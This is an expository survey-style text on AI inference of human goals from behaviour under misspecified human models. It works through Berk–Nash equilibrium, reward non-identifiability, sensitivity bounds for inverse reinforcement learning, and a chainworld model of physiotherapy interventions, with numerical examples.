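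Adding c = 2 to the list solves the problem. If the car initially treats c = 1, 2 and 4 as equally likely and assumes the same 10% error rate, it expects 6.03 from B and 5.17 from A. It offers B in every round, and the passenger earns 8 each time. The car never learns whether c is 2 or 4, but this doesn't reduce the passenger's earnings.

The car with two candidates would do worse if it assumed a larger error rate. At 20%, it would expect 4.4 from offering A even if it were sure that c was 1, because its estimate would include the chance that the passenger accepts by mistake. It would offer A in every round, and the passenger would earn 2 each time, unless the car also learned that its assumed error rate was too high.

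The offers also determine which wrong candidate fits best. With the same passenger, the car would become sure that c was 1 if engineers made it offer A more often than B, and sure that c was 4 if they made it offer B more often. Both beliefs would be false. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) analyses long-run learning in this way, by tracking how often the learner has taken each action.

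### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Esponda and Pouzo describe where this kind of learning can end. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the learner's actions are the best ones given its beliefs, and its beliefs include only the candidates that best fit the data those actions produce. To measure fit, they average the KL divergence over the learner's actions, weighting each action by how often the learner takes it:

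K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) × KL divergence between the true results of x and the results that θ predicts, with the sum running over the actions x

Here θ is a candidate and σ(x) is the probability that the learner takes action x. An action the learner never takes has zero weight, so a candidate can be completely wrong about that action and still fit perfectly.

Always offering C is a Berk–Nash equilibrium for the car with two candidates. Both candidates fit the passenger's response to C perfectly, so the car may divide its belief between them in any proportion, and C is its best offer if it is at least 94.3% sure that c is 1. There is no other equilibrium. If the car kept offering A, it would become sure that c was 1 and prefer C. If it kept offering B, it would become sure that c was 4 and prefer A.

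Esponda and Pouzo prove that if a learner's behaviour settles down, it does so at a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Their proof covers learners who maximise their immediate payoff when payoffs are subject to small random changes, and it extends to far-sighted learners under a further condition. Economists already knew that a learner with a well-specified model could keep false beliefs because experimenting would have lowered its payoff too much. With a misspecified model, the beliefs can stay false even if the learner never stops experimenting. For example, a car that offered A in every tenth round and C in the others would just become more confident that c was 1.

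Behaviour may also fail to settle on one action. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller can charge 2 or 10. True sales are 34 at the lower price and 2 at the higher one, so the lower price earns 68 and the higher one 20. The seller considers only demand lines that are too flat to fit both points. If the seller keeps charging 2, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 at the higher price, which would earn 100, so the seller raises the price. If the seller keeps charging 10, every line that fits predicts higher earnings at the lower price. In the only equilibrium, the seller mixes the two prices, charging 10 one time in 36. The seller then earns on average only about 1.3 less per period than by always charging 2, so even a persistent error can cause only a small loss.

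A wrong model can also lead to the right decision. In another example, tax rates rise with income, but a worker thinks that tax is a fixed amount plus a constant share of income. Under the paper's assumptions, the best-fitting share equals the tax rate on extra income, averaged over incomes near what the worker earns. This is all the worker needs to know to choose the right amount of effort. A worker whose model leaves out the fixed amount mistakes the average rate on all income for the rate on extra income, and works too hard.

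Beliefs about how to influence people are especially easy to get wrong in this way. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. The performances vary at random, so they usually improve after a bad one and decline after a good one, whatever the instructor does. The instructor doesn't allow for this and concludes that criticism works and praise backfires. In equilibrium, the instructor criticises even some performances that are better than average. An AI that sent reminders only after unusually bad days could overestimate how much they help for the same reason.

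In these examples the learner faces the same situation each time. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2015) extends the approach to problems in which actions also change the situation. An AI assistant usually faces this kind of problem, since its proposals affect both the person's situation and what the assistant sees them do in it.

### When behaviour fits several goals

Richer data can't always reveal a person's goals, even if the true model is among the candidates. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed. He may value smoking, or he may be addicted and convinced that he would start again if he quit. Both explanations predict that he will smoke in many situations, but an assistant should offer him cigarettes only if he values smoking.

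Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general argument. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, where the planner is whatever turns the rewards into behaviour, including all the person's biases. They let the AI know exactly what the person would do in every situation, so more observations can't help. Even then, any reward function fits, because some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. A passenger who always stops for a doughnut, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

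| What the passenger wants | How the passenger decides |
|---|---|
| A vegan meal | Plans well but gives in to temptation nearby |
| A doughnut | Always takes the best action |
| To avoid doughnuts | Always takes the worst action |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine whatever the rewards |

The descriptions predict the same behaviour, so Bayes' rule doesn't change their relative probabilities. An AI that maximises the wrong reward function may do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, for any policy the AI follows, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half the largest possible.

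Preferring the simplest explanation can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any description that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour. The last three rows of the table need little more than that, because a program can build them from the behaviour with a few extra instructions. Reversing both the rewards and the planner also adds almost nothing to the program's length, so the description with opposite goals is about as simple as the original.

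The true description probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers can influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann give informal reasons for thinking the true description is longer, but this is a conjecture. The results also depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true description was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one.

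People infer one another's goals and often agree about what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that an AI given a few of them could infer the rest from data. Their theorem covers every conceivable planner, so it shows that some assumption is necessary but doesn't establish how strong it has to be.

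Several methods already use such assumptions. The Boltzmann model with a positive β excludes a person who always takes the worst action. Reddy and colleagues inferred people's false beliefs from tasks with known rewards. If those beliefs stay the same, they can help to interpret the same people's actions when the goal is unknown. Steinhardt and Evans discuss using the choices people make after careful reflection as a guide to their values, but turning this into a safe algorithm remains difficult.

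Each assumption narrows the set of candidate models and may exclude the true one. An AI that assumed its passenger was Boltzmann-rational would conclude that someone who stopped for a doughnut every time wanted doughnuts. Without that assumption, the AI would have to consider the other explanations again, and it couldn't tell them apart by observing behaviour.

A narrower version of the problem affects overrides. An override may mean that the effort of overriding, c, is low or that the person strongly disagrees with the proposal. The passenger in the three-route example expects to lose 3 from A and 1.5 from B, with c = 2. A passenger for whom all three values were twice as large would respond to every offer in the same way.

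An AI can separate the two explanations if it knows how much the person expects to lose, as the car in the three-route example does. In Çelikok and colleagues' experiments, the AI knew the rewards and assumed that c was the same everywhere. Their general framework lets c vary with the situation and the replacement action, which may be more realistic but makes overrides harder to interpret. Suppose a passenger dislikes route A equally at all times but is tired by evening, which raises c from 2 to 4. The passenger overrides A in the morning and accepts it in the evening. An AI that assumed a constant c would conclude that the passenger minded the route less in the evening.

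## How errors in the human model distort inferred goals

An AI that infers what a person wants relies on a model of human decisions, and no such model is exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) identified conditions under which a slightly wrong model leads to only slightly wrong goals. Under those conditions, better models would steadily make AI assistants more reliable. Skalse and Abate found, in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and two later papers, that without such conditions even a tiny error in the model can leave the AI with badly wrong goals.

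Hong and colleagues represent a person's goal as one or more numbers, g, such as the value of reaching a certain place. Their AI picks the single g that makes the observed actions most likely instead of keeping a probability distribution over goals, because this method scales better to large problems. With enough data, a Bayesian AI would usually concentrate its belief on the same value.

### How a tiny error can hide the goal

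When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred goal. For any human model and any record of actions, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the model's predictions in every situation, but whose true goal is far from the one the AI infers.

Their example amounts to a person setting a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. The person wants the dial low if g is near 0 and high if g is near 1. The AI assumes the person is Boltzmann-rational, sees one setting, say 0.99, and infers that g is near 1.

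The real person is also Boltzmann-rational, with one exception. If their g is below 0.001, they are about a billion times likelier than the AI assumes to choose a setting inside a tiny window around 0.99. An AI that knew this would treat a setting in that window as overwhelming evidence that g is near 0. But if the window is a trillionth of the dial wide, a person with such a g chooses a setting inside it only about once in 1,700 attempts, so the assumed model describes them almost perfectly. The KL divergence between the person and the model is about 0.01, roughly half the divergence between the acceptance rates of 70% and 60% in the earlier detour example.

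The general proof puts a window like this around every action in the record. Hong and colleagues state that the squared error then exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two goals. This is slightly too strong, because an estimate in the middle of the range is never further than half the range from the truth, so its squared error is at most a quarter of that largest squared distance. The construction guarantees an error of about a quarter.

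They also argue that such a case is unlikely in practice, because the person's quirk has to affect exactly the actions the AI happened to record. A typical record of the same person would contain ordinary settings, mostly towards the low end, from which the AI would infer the goal correctly.

### When a better model gives a better estimate

The encouraging result requires a condition named strong log-concavity. If we plot the logarithm of an action's probability against g, the curve must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola −(c/2)g². Under this condition,

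expected value of (ĝ − g)² ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

where ĝ is the goal the AI infers and g is the true one. The divergence is between the person's real behaviour and what the model predicts for someone with the true goal, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The constant c measures curvature here, and has nothing to do with the effort cost of an override.

With unlimited data, the AI picks the goal ĝ that fits the data best. Given the curvature condition, ĝ must fit better than the true goal g by at least (c/2)(ĝ − g)², measured as average log-probability per action. The model with the true goal falls short of a perfect fit by the KL divergence, so ĝ can fit better than g by at most that amount. Therefore (c/2)(ĝ − g)² is at most the divergence. This version of the argument requires the curvature condition only for the AI's own model, where its designers can check it. Hong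 and colleagues also impose it on the real person's behaviour.

The bound depends heavily on c. Suppose a left turn is better for a passenger by g = 1, and the passenger is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.5, so they turn left 62% of the time. An AI that assumes β = 1 will infer that g is 0.5, and the KL divergence is 0.028. If the AI considers only values of g between −2 and 2, c is 0.105 and the bound allows an error of up to 0.73, not far above the actual error of 0.5. If it considers values between −5 and 5, c falls to 0.0066 and the bound allows an error of up to 2.9. c falls because people with extreme goals almost always turn the same way, so it is hard to tell from their behaviour which extreme goal they have.

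Log-concavity can also fail in simple problems. It requires, roughly, that once an action becomes less attractive as g rises, it never becomes more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a 3 × 3 grid, where moving up from the centre is best if g is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Seeing someone move up therefore supports both low and high values of g.

Two corollaries bound the KL divergence itself for particular biases. With A available actions, a largest reward of R and a discount factor of γ, a person with false beliefs about the dynamics differs from the model by at most

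2AR/(1 − γ)² × error in the transition probabilities

where the error is the largest sum of absolute differences for any state and action. A myopic person with discount factor γ₁, whom the AI models with γ₂, differs from the model by at most

2AR/((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)) × |γ₁ − γ₂|

These bounds approach zero as the bias does, but they are very loose. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the bound allows a divergence of up to 1,500 when one outcome is misjudged by one percentage point. Confusing discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98 allows a divergence of up to 500.

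### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues used those values for the number of actions, the reward and the discount factor in a gridworld experiment, where the inferred goals were much more accurate than the bounds guarantee. A simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and risked slipping into lava on the way. The AI had to infer only the value of the distant goal, which it assumed was between 1 and 4. In three layouts, the researchers gave the person either too little fear of slipping or too low a discount factor, while the AI assumed the person had neither bias.

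A person who underestimates the risk of slipping heads for the distant goal too readily, and a myopic person stops at the waypoint too often. An AI that doesn't account for these biases can mistake either habit for a difference in how much the person values the goal. In all three layouts, the error in the inferred value was small when the KL divergence was small. The divergence predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did, because the same false belief changed behaviour more in one layout than in the others.

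The researchers found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, where the AI had to infer the position of the landing pad. They simulated pilots who misjudged the sideways thrust and pilots who were still learning to fly.

They then collected flights from ten colleagues at Berkeley and trained one policy to imitate all of them. These people tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers mixed more of the imitation policy into a model of a near-optimal pilot, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate.

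This test gives limited evidence about real people. Its "true human" was a single policy fitted to ten people's pooled flights, so it can't show what happens with one person's habits. The assumed model also improved by moving in a straight line towards that policy, whereas a psychologist who adds one realistic bias to a model but leaves out another may not bring it closer to the truth.

### Why a small reward error doesn't guarantee a small loss

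Hong and colleagues bound the error in the inferred reward, not the resulting loss in the human's return. An AI usually infers a reward to act on it in a new environment, and some environments magnify small errors. Suppose a person values apples at 0.52 and pears at 0.48, and the AI swaps these values. The squared error is only 0.0032. If the AI chooses between one apple and one pear, the person loses 0.04, but if it chooses between a million of each, they lose 40,000. The loss therefore can't be bounded without knowing something about where the AI will act.

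An AI can infer the wrong goals even with a correct human model. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward function learned this way can rank policies in the opposite order to the true reward function if the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old one's, even in a single state. Several reward functions explain the same behaviour in the old environment, and they may rank policies differently in the new one.

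The squared error can also mislead in a familiar environment. In this invented example, an AI has to decide between a left and a right turn:

| True advantage of left | Inferred advantage of left | Squared error | What the AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Left, correctly |
| 1 | 10 | 81 | Left, correctly |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0004 | Right, wrongly |

Skalse and Abate (2024) criticise Hong and colleagues for this reason in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, and compare reward functions by how they rank policies. But a ranking doesn't show how much better one policy is than another. In the last row the person loses only 0.01, while in the first row an AI that had to weigh the left turn against a known delay with a penalty of 0.7 would decide wrongly.

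### Which errors the standard models tolerate

In their first paper, Skalse and Abate ask when an AI with unlimited data is certain to infer a usable reward function. They use two standards for "usable". The looser one requires the inferred and true reward functions to have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the AI can't find or carry out an optimal policy and must choose among worse ones.

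They apply these standards to three human models: optimality, Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation. A person who maximises causal entropy seeks reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for keeping their choices random. Such a person accounts for their own future randomness when planning, whereas in the Boltzmann formula used here, the value of each action is calculated as if optimal behaviour will follow.

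| Assumed human model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None; even a correct model doesn't reveal the ranking |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong β only |
| Causal entropy maximisation | Some, with no simple description | A wrong α only |

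An AI that assumes optimality takes every action at face value, so it has no way to discount a mistake. The Boltzmann model is much more forgiving. It can have the wrong probabilities for every action and still lead the AI to the right policy, provided that in each situation the person's commonest choice is the best one. The passenger who stops at the doughnut shop every time fails this test at the shop door. This makes precise the earlier point that the Boltzmann model allows only for unsystematic mistakes. (Skalse and Abate expect that most sensible algorithms would also cope with a person who never takes some of the bad actions.)

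A wrong β preserves the ranking of policies because β and the rewards appear only as a product in the Boltzmann formula. If the AI assumes a β twice as large as the true one, it halves every inferred reward, as in the junction example, where it inferred 0.5 instead of 1.

This reassurance applies only to an AI that has unlimited data and is free to rescale the rewards. With little data, assuming too high a β still makes the AI much too sure of the goal. An AI that already knows the size of some rewards can't rescale them to make up for a wrong β, so it has to distort something else.

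### Slightly wrong discounting and beliefs

None of the three models is robust to an error in the person's assumed discount factor or in their assumed beliefs about what actions do. Skalse and Abate showed that even a small error of this kind is not guaranteed to lead to a reward function with similar optimal policies, although they had at first supposed it would.

The STARC scale measures the difference between two reward functions, where 0 means they rank policies the same way and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart. If the human model has any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small, it is provably impossible to guarantee that the inferred reward function is less than 0.5 from the true one. In the worst case, the inferred reward function is as far from the true one as an arbitrary reward function would be.

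A small error in the assumed discount factor can lead an AI to infer the wrong goal. Suppose a person can drive from home to work directly or by way of a shop, and their reward function makes the direct route better by 1. Their discount factor is 0.95, but the AI assumes 0.96. A second reward function adds 192 for arriving at the shop and subtracts 200 for leaving it one step later. At a discount factor of 0.96, the 200 counts as 192 and the two changes cancel, so the AI can't tell from the person's choices which reward function is right. At 0.95, the 200 counts as only 190, so the second reward function adds 2 to the shop route and makes it better than the direct one. An AI that adopted this reward function and later corrected the discount factor would take the wrong route.

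An AI that is wrong about what a person believes can infer the opposite of their actual preference. In a variant of Skalse and Abate's example, a person walks on a grid and wrongly thinks the floor is slippery, so that a step to the right is equally likely to end directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. They like moving diagonally to the right, which is worth 2, and dislike moving directly right, which is worth −1. Moves to the left have the opposite values, and moves straight up or down are worth 0. On a slippery floor, a step to the right would be worth 1 on average, which is better than any other step, so the person steps right. The AI knows the floor isn't slippery and assumes the person knows it too. It therefore infers that the person likes moving directly right, and helps them do so even though they dislike it.

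Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous human model is robust to small, arbitrary changes in behaviour. A model is continuous if a slight change in the rewards changes behaviour only slightly. The simplest reason for this result is that people with weak preferences behave almost alike, even when they prefer opposite options. With β = 1, someone who prefers left by 0.01 turns left 50.25% of the time, and someone who prefers right by 0.01 does so 49.75% of the time. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to mistake one preference for the other.

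Excluding very small rewards wouldn't solve this, because a reward function can contain large rewards that almost cancel, like the 192 and the 200, so that only a tiny remainder influences the person. However, in the environment where the AI observed the person, getting a preference of 0.01 wrong loses them very little reward. This mistake counts as a complete failure because each loss is measured relative to the gap between the best and the worst policy.

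### Where the optimistic and pessimistic results meet

For myopia, Hong and colleagues prove that the reward error shrinks to zero with the error in the discount factor, while Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in that factor can be ruinous. Both theorems can hold because of the curvature constant c. If two reward functions explain a person's behaviour equally well, as the two in the shop example do, the probability of the data doesn't fall as the AI moves from one to the other. The curvature in that direction is zero, so c is zero and the bound of 2/c times the divergence no longer limits the reward error.

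Hong and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that exactly one goal fits the data best. They call this assumption strong, but make it to study errors in the human model separately from ambiguity about goals. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate it. Their own definition is also demanding, because a single pair of reward functions, however contrived, is enough for a model to fail. They accept that rare counterexamples may not matter if the AI has good prior knowledge of which rewards are likely.

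Which result applies therefore depends largely on how many reward functions the AI considers. In the experiments by Hong and colleagues, the AI had to find one unknown number, such as the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad, so it could not infer rewards of 192 and −200 at a shop. An AI that learns a reward for every possible transition could infer such rewards.

Restricting which reward functions the AI considers can fix the problem in extreme cases. Skalse and Abate point out that if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are best, so a mistake about it may do no harm. But any restriction risks ruling out the reward function that describes what the person wants.

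The theorems also don't cover the kind of person in the doughnut example. Skalse and Abate's three models all use exponential discounting, and in their longest paper they list hyperbolic discounting and loss aversion as topics for further work. They expect the sensitivity to false beliefs to carry over to almost any sensible model, because it arises from people caring about the average result of an action.

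### Reading too much into a choice

The guarantee for a wrong β doesn't cover an AI that learns from a few choices, and for such an AI it can matter whether the assumed β is too high or too low. Jeon and colleagues tested this for one kind of rationality. In their simulation, a robot is heading for a goal and may cross lava. A person can either switch it off or push it onto a different path. Switching it off when a push was possible suggests that every path the person could have pushed it onto was bad.

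The strength of this inference depends on how carefully the person chose between the two kinds of feedback. Jeon and colleagues model this with a separate Boltzmann parameter, β₀, which is 0 if the person picks at random. They simulated people with various values of β₀ and robots that assumed values from 0 to 10, and averaged the results over 50 reward functions. They compared the robot's posterior with the one it would have reached using the true β₀, and measured regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward function.

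Overestimating β₀, which measures how carefully the person chose, did the most harm when its true value was 0. The posterior was then far from the correct one, and regret was high. When the person chose with at least moderate care (a true β₀ of 2.5 or more), the posterior stayed close to the correct one even if the robot's estimate of β₀ was wrong.

A robot that treats a random choice as deliberate can become falsely confident about what a person wants. Suppose it thinks that people who hate lava would switch it off 90% of the time and that people who don't mind lava would do so 10% of the time. If it starts out thinking the two are equally likely, one press of the switch makes it 90% sure that the person hates lava. But if the person decided by tossing a coin, the press is no evidence either way. A robot that assumed a coin toss would stay at 50%, so it would learn nothing from a person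 who chose carefully, but it wouldn't be misled.

Jeon and colleagues concluded that if a person seems to choose poorly between kinds of feedback, it is safer to ignore that choice. They also found that assuming the true β₀ didn't always give the lowest regret. The experiment varied only how well people chose the kind of feedback, so it doesn't establish that overestimating rationality is always worse than underestimating it.

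### When a known bias reveals more

If the AI has the right model of a person's bias, the bias can make their goals easier to infer. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found this in *Human irrationality* by simulating biased people who planned with altered versions of the Bellman equation. In the standard equation, the value of a state is the expected immediate reward plus discounted future value of the best action.

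| Part of the equation they changed | The resulting bias |
|---|---|
| Choosing the highest value | Boltzmann-rational choices |
| Transition probabilities | Optimism, pessimism, or a false sense of how predictable outcomes are |
| Rewards | Different sensitivity to losses and gains |
| Adding up rewards | Caring about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | Too much discounting, hyperbolic discounting, or looking only a few steps ahead |

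The researchers generated 20 random decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. An AI that knew the person's exact bias watched up to 30 actions and updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule. After 30 actions, every bias except altered sensitivity to losses and gains had at least one strength at which the AI inferred the rewards better than it did from a perfectly rational person. Optimism helped most, followed by a false sense of predictability, at a setting where people underestimated how predictable outcomes were.

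A rational person's actions may not reveal their goals, because people with different goals can act the same way. In a gridworld with holes in the ice, a rational person walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 0 or 1. A person who looks only five steps ahead takes the smaller reward if it is worth 1, so the AI can infer its value from what they do.

A simulated driving task produced the same effect. The driver had one of four reward functions and planned three, five or seven steps ahead. With seven steps, all four reward functions led to much the same manoeuvre, so the AI did almost no better than guessing, and the geometric mean of the probability it gave to the true reward function was 25%. With three steps the mean was 50%, because a short-sighted driver who cared enough about speed swerved off the road to overtake.

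Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems an AI can learn nothing about the rewards from rational behaviour but can identify them completely from Boltzmann-rational behaviour. If left is always the better turn, a rational passenger always turns left, however much better it is. A Boltzmann-rational passenger with β = 1 turns left 73% of the time if the advantage is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 2, so an AI that sees enough turns can tell which advantage is correct. The AI has to know β, because a passenger with β = 2 and an advantage of 1 would also turn left 88% of the time.

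The same biases mislead an AI that lacks the right model of them. When the AI assumed Boltzmann rationality with β = 10 and the person had a different bias, its inferences were sometimes worse than its prior. In the gridworld, an AI that saw a short-sighted person go to the nearer reward concluded that the farther one could not be worth much more, but the person had not looked far enough ahead to consider it. Chan and colleagues scored each inference by the negative logarithm of the probability that the AI gave to the true reward function, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. With 64 equally likely candidates, an AI that learned nothing would score 4.16, and one that became 99% sure of a false candidate would score at least 4.6.

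An approximate model of the bias often avoided this. In many cases, an AI that assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. An AI also did better if it mistook a person who looked only a few steps ahead for one who discounted heavily, or the reverse. These averages don't contradict the worst-case theorems about discount factors, because the simulations involved only a small set of possible rewards. But to learn more from a biased person than from a rational one, the AI needs a precise model of the bias.

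## How a wrong human model lowers the human's return

An AI that knows exactly what a person wants can still help badly if it wrongly predicts how the person will respond to its help. It may then choose a policy that would suit someone who responds as predicted, but not this person. The person's loss of return depends more on whether the error in the human model changes what the AI does than on how large the error is.

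### A general bound

Suppose the AI knows the rewards and how the world works, and only its human model is wrong. Write J(π) for the return the person would really get if the AI followed policy π, and Ĵ(π) for the return the AI predicts. The AI follows π̂, the policy with the highest Ĵ, while the policy that is really best, π*, has the highest J. If the AI's prediction is off by at most e for every policy, then

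J(π*) ≤ Ĵ(π*) + e ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + e ≤ J(π̂) + 2e

The first and last steps allow for the largest possible error, and the middle step holds because the AI prefers π̂. The person therefore loses at most 2e. The factor of 2 arises because the AI can underrate the best policy and also overrate the one it chooses. If two policies are really worth 10 and 8.2, but the AI predicts 9 and 9.2, the AI chooses the second, and two errors of 1 lead to a loss of 1.8.

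Only the errors about these two policies matter:

loss ≤ (J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)) + (Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂))

An AI that overrates every policy by 5 therefore causes no loss at all.

A human model predicts actions, so the next step is to turn errors about actions into errors about returns. The L1 distance between two sets of probabilities is the sum of their absolute differences. If a person turns left 50% of the time and the AI predicts 50.5%, the distance is 0.01. Suppose the distance is at most ε in every situation, and each reward lies between 0 and R. At a single step, the wrong probabilities can change the expected return by at most εR/(1 − γ). The error can recur at every step, as in the bound that Dimitrakakis and colleagues proved for mistaken beliefs, so e is at most εR/(1 − γ)², and

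loss ≤ 2εR/(1 − γ)²

With ε = 0.01, R = 1 and γ = 0.95, the person loses at most 8 out of a possible return of 20. A more careful calculation halves this limit to 4, because when the AI wrongly adds probability to one action, it must take the same amount away from others.

Losses can be close to 4 if one mistake has permanent effects. For example, a machine might give its operator a reward of 1 per step until they press the wrong button, which stops it permanently. The AI chooses between two control panels. The operator never presses the wrong button on the first panel, but presses it on 1% of steps on the second. The AI predicts 0.5% for both, so ε is 0.01 in each case and the AI rates the panels equally. If it picks the second, the operator's return is 16.8 instead of 20. If the wrong button forfeited only one step's reward, the same error would reduce the return by just 0.2.

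### When the loss jumps or vanishes

The bound is useless for a person whose responses are all-or-nothing. If the AI is certain that the person will accept a proposal they are certain to override, ε is 2 and the bound is 1,600. The actual loss stays constant over wide ranges of error and jumps between them.

In the three-route example, routes A, B and C are worth 10, 8 and 4, and the passenger wrongly prefers C. They override A if the effort cost c is below 3, and B if c is below 1.5. The true c is 2, but the car assigns probability 1 to some other value.

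| Effort cost the car assumes | Route it offers | What the passenger does | True return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | C | Accepts | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 up to 3 | B | Accepts | 8 | 0 |
| 3 or more | A | Overrides | 2 | 6 |

An assumed cost of 2.9 does not lower the passenger's return, even though it is off by almost half the true value. An assumed cost of 3 lowers the return by 6, and a higher estimate, even 100, lowers it no further.

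Overestimating the cost is also worse for the passenger here than underestimating it. A car that assumes too high a cost leaves the passenger with 2, when driving alone would have given them 4. A car that assumes too low a cost offers C, which the passenger would have chosen alone. In a single decision like this one, underestimating c can't make the passenger worse off than having no AI, provided that the car is right about everything else. This is because the real passenger will accept any route that the car expects a less tolerant passenger to accept.

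The jumps are smaller if people's chance of accepting a route falls gradually as the loss they expect from it rises. Suppose the true c is 2.9 and the car assumes 3.1. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the car offers A, the passenger overrides it, and the return is 1.1 instead of 8. Now suppose the passenger accepts a route with probability 1/(1 + e^(x − c)), where x is the loss they expect from it. They accept A 47.5% of the time, while the car predicts 52.5%. The car still correctly judges B to be the better offer, so the error doesn't lower the return.

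### A simple model of someone doing physiotherapy

If some errors do no harm, an AI might need only a human model much simpler than the truth. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) works out when this is possible for "frictionful" tasks, which take sustained effort and give little immediate reward. Its main example is physiotherapy for an injured shoulder.

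Their model, the chainworld, puts the person on a line of states that represent progress and end at the goal, a recovered shoulder. At each step the person either does the exercises or skips them. Exercising carries an immediate penalty, called the burden, and may move them one state closer to the goal. Skipping may set them back, or they may give up altogether, which also has some value to them. The person plans perfectly but may discount the future so heavily that they never reach the goal.

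Here the AI can raise the person's discount factor for one step, for example by asking them to imagine a future event as if it were happening now. It can also reduce the burden for one step, for example by awarding a badge. It doesn't propose actions, and it incurs a penalty for each intervention.

Let G be the value of the goal, b the burden and γ the person's discount factor. If every session brings progress, then the value of exercising until recovery, starting k sessions from the goal, is

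γᵏG − b(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

The first term is the discounted goal and the second is the total discounted burden. (If a session brings progress only with probability p, γᵏ becomes qᵏ, where q = γp/(1 − γ(1 − p)).) Suppose G is 10, b is 1, γ is 0.5 and giving up has a value of 0. An intervention can raise γ to 0.8 or cut b to 0.6.

| Sessions from the goal | Value with no help | With γ raised to 0.8 | With b cut to 0.6 |
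|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | −1.3 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −1.6 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

The person exercises when the value is positive. With one or two sessions left, they need no help. With three left, either intervention works, so the AI should use the one that uses fewer resources. With four left, only the change in discounting works. With five left, neither works, so the AI should not intervene.

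Nofshin and colleagues prove that the AI's best policy for any chainworld has a "three-window" form. The AI does nothing far from the goal, intervenes in the middle, and does nothing again near the goal. Any of the windows can be empty. If the penalty for intervening is high, the middle window starts closer to the goal, because the AI should begin only when the value of reaching the goal outweighs the penalties for all the interventions still to come.

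The windows differ between people, so the AI has to infer the parameters of each person's chainworld. In one of the paper's examples, a very short-sighted person with a high burden needs help only at the last step before the goal. An equally short-sighted person with a low burden needs help at every step except the last.

### Models that call for the same help

Nofshin and colleagues count two human models as equivalent if the AI's best policy is the same for both. The models may have different states, rewards and probabilities, and may even predict different behaviour. If the AI plans with an equivalent model instead of the true one, the loss is zero.

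This standard is looser than that of Çelikok and colleagues, whose behavioural classes group models that predict the same response to every proposal. Suppose the app's badges annoy someone and make them less likely to exercise. A model in which badges have no effect predicts this person's behaviour wrongly, but it and the correct model both imply that the AI shouldn't award badges.

Every human model whose best help has three windows is equivalent to some chainworld. The researchers show that this covers several more realistic cases:

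- people who become less likely to give up as they approach the goal
- people whose progress has several dimensions, such as strength and the ability to do daily tasks, if a single measure of distance can summarise them
- people who may suddenly give up for any of several reasons, such as a new injury
- people on whom the interventions backfire

Whether two human models lead the AI to the same choice depends on the options it has. In the three-route example, the car should choose route B whether the passenger's effort cost c is 1.6 or 2.9. Suppose a new route opened that was worth 9 but that the passenger thought was 2 worse than route C. The car should offer it if c = 2.9, but not if c = 1.6, because the passenger would then override it. A human model that has worked well for one set of options may therefore fail when an update adds a new option.

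The theorem also guarantees only that a suitable chainworld exists. In the experiments, the AI picks the parameters that make the person's past behaviour most likely, and the chainworld that best predicts behaviour may not be the one that leads the AI to give the right help.

### How wrong the simple model can be

To test this, Nofshin and colleagues simulated 200 people for 15 episodes in each condition. They left out people whom even a fully informed AI could not have led to the goal. They compared the chainworld AI with five alternatives, including learning without any human model, always giving the same intervention, and acting at random.

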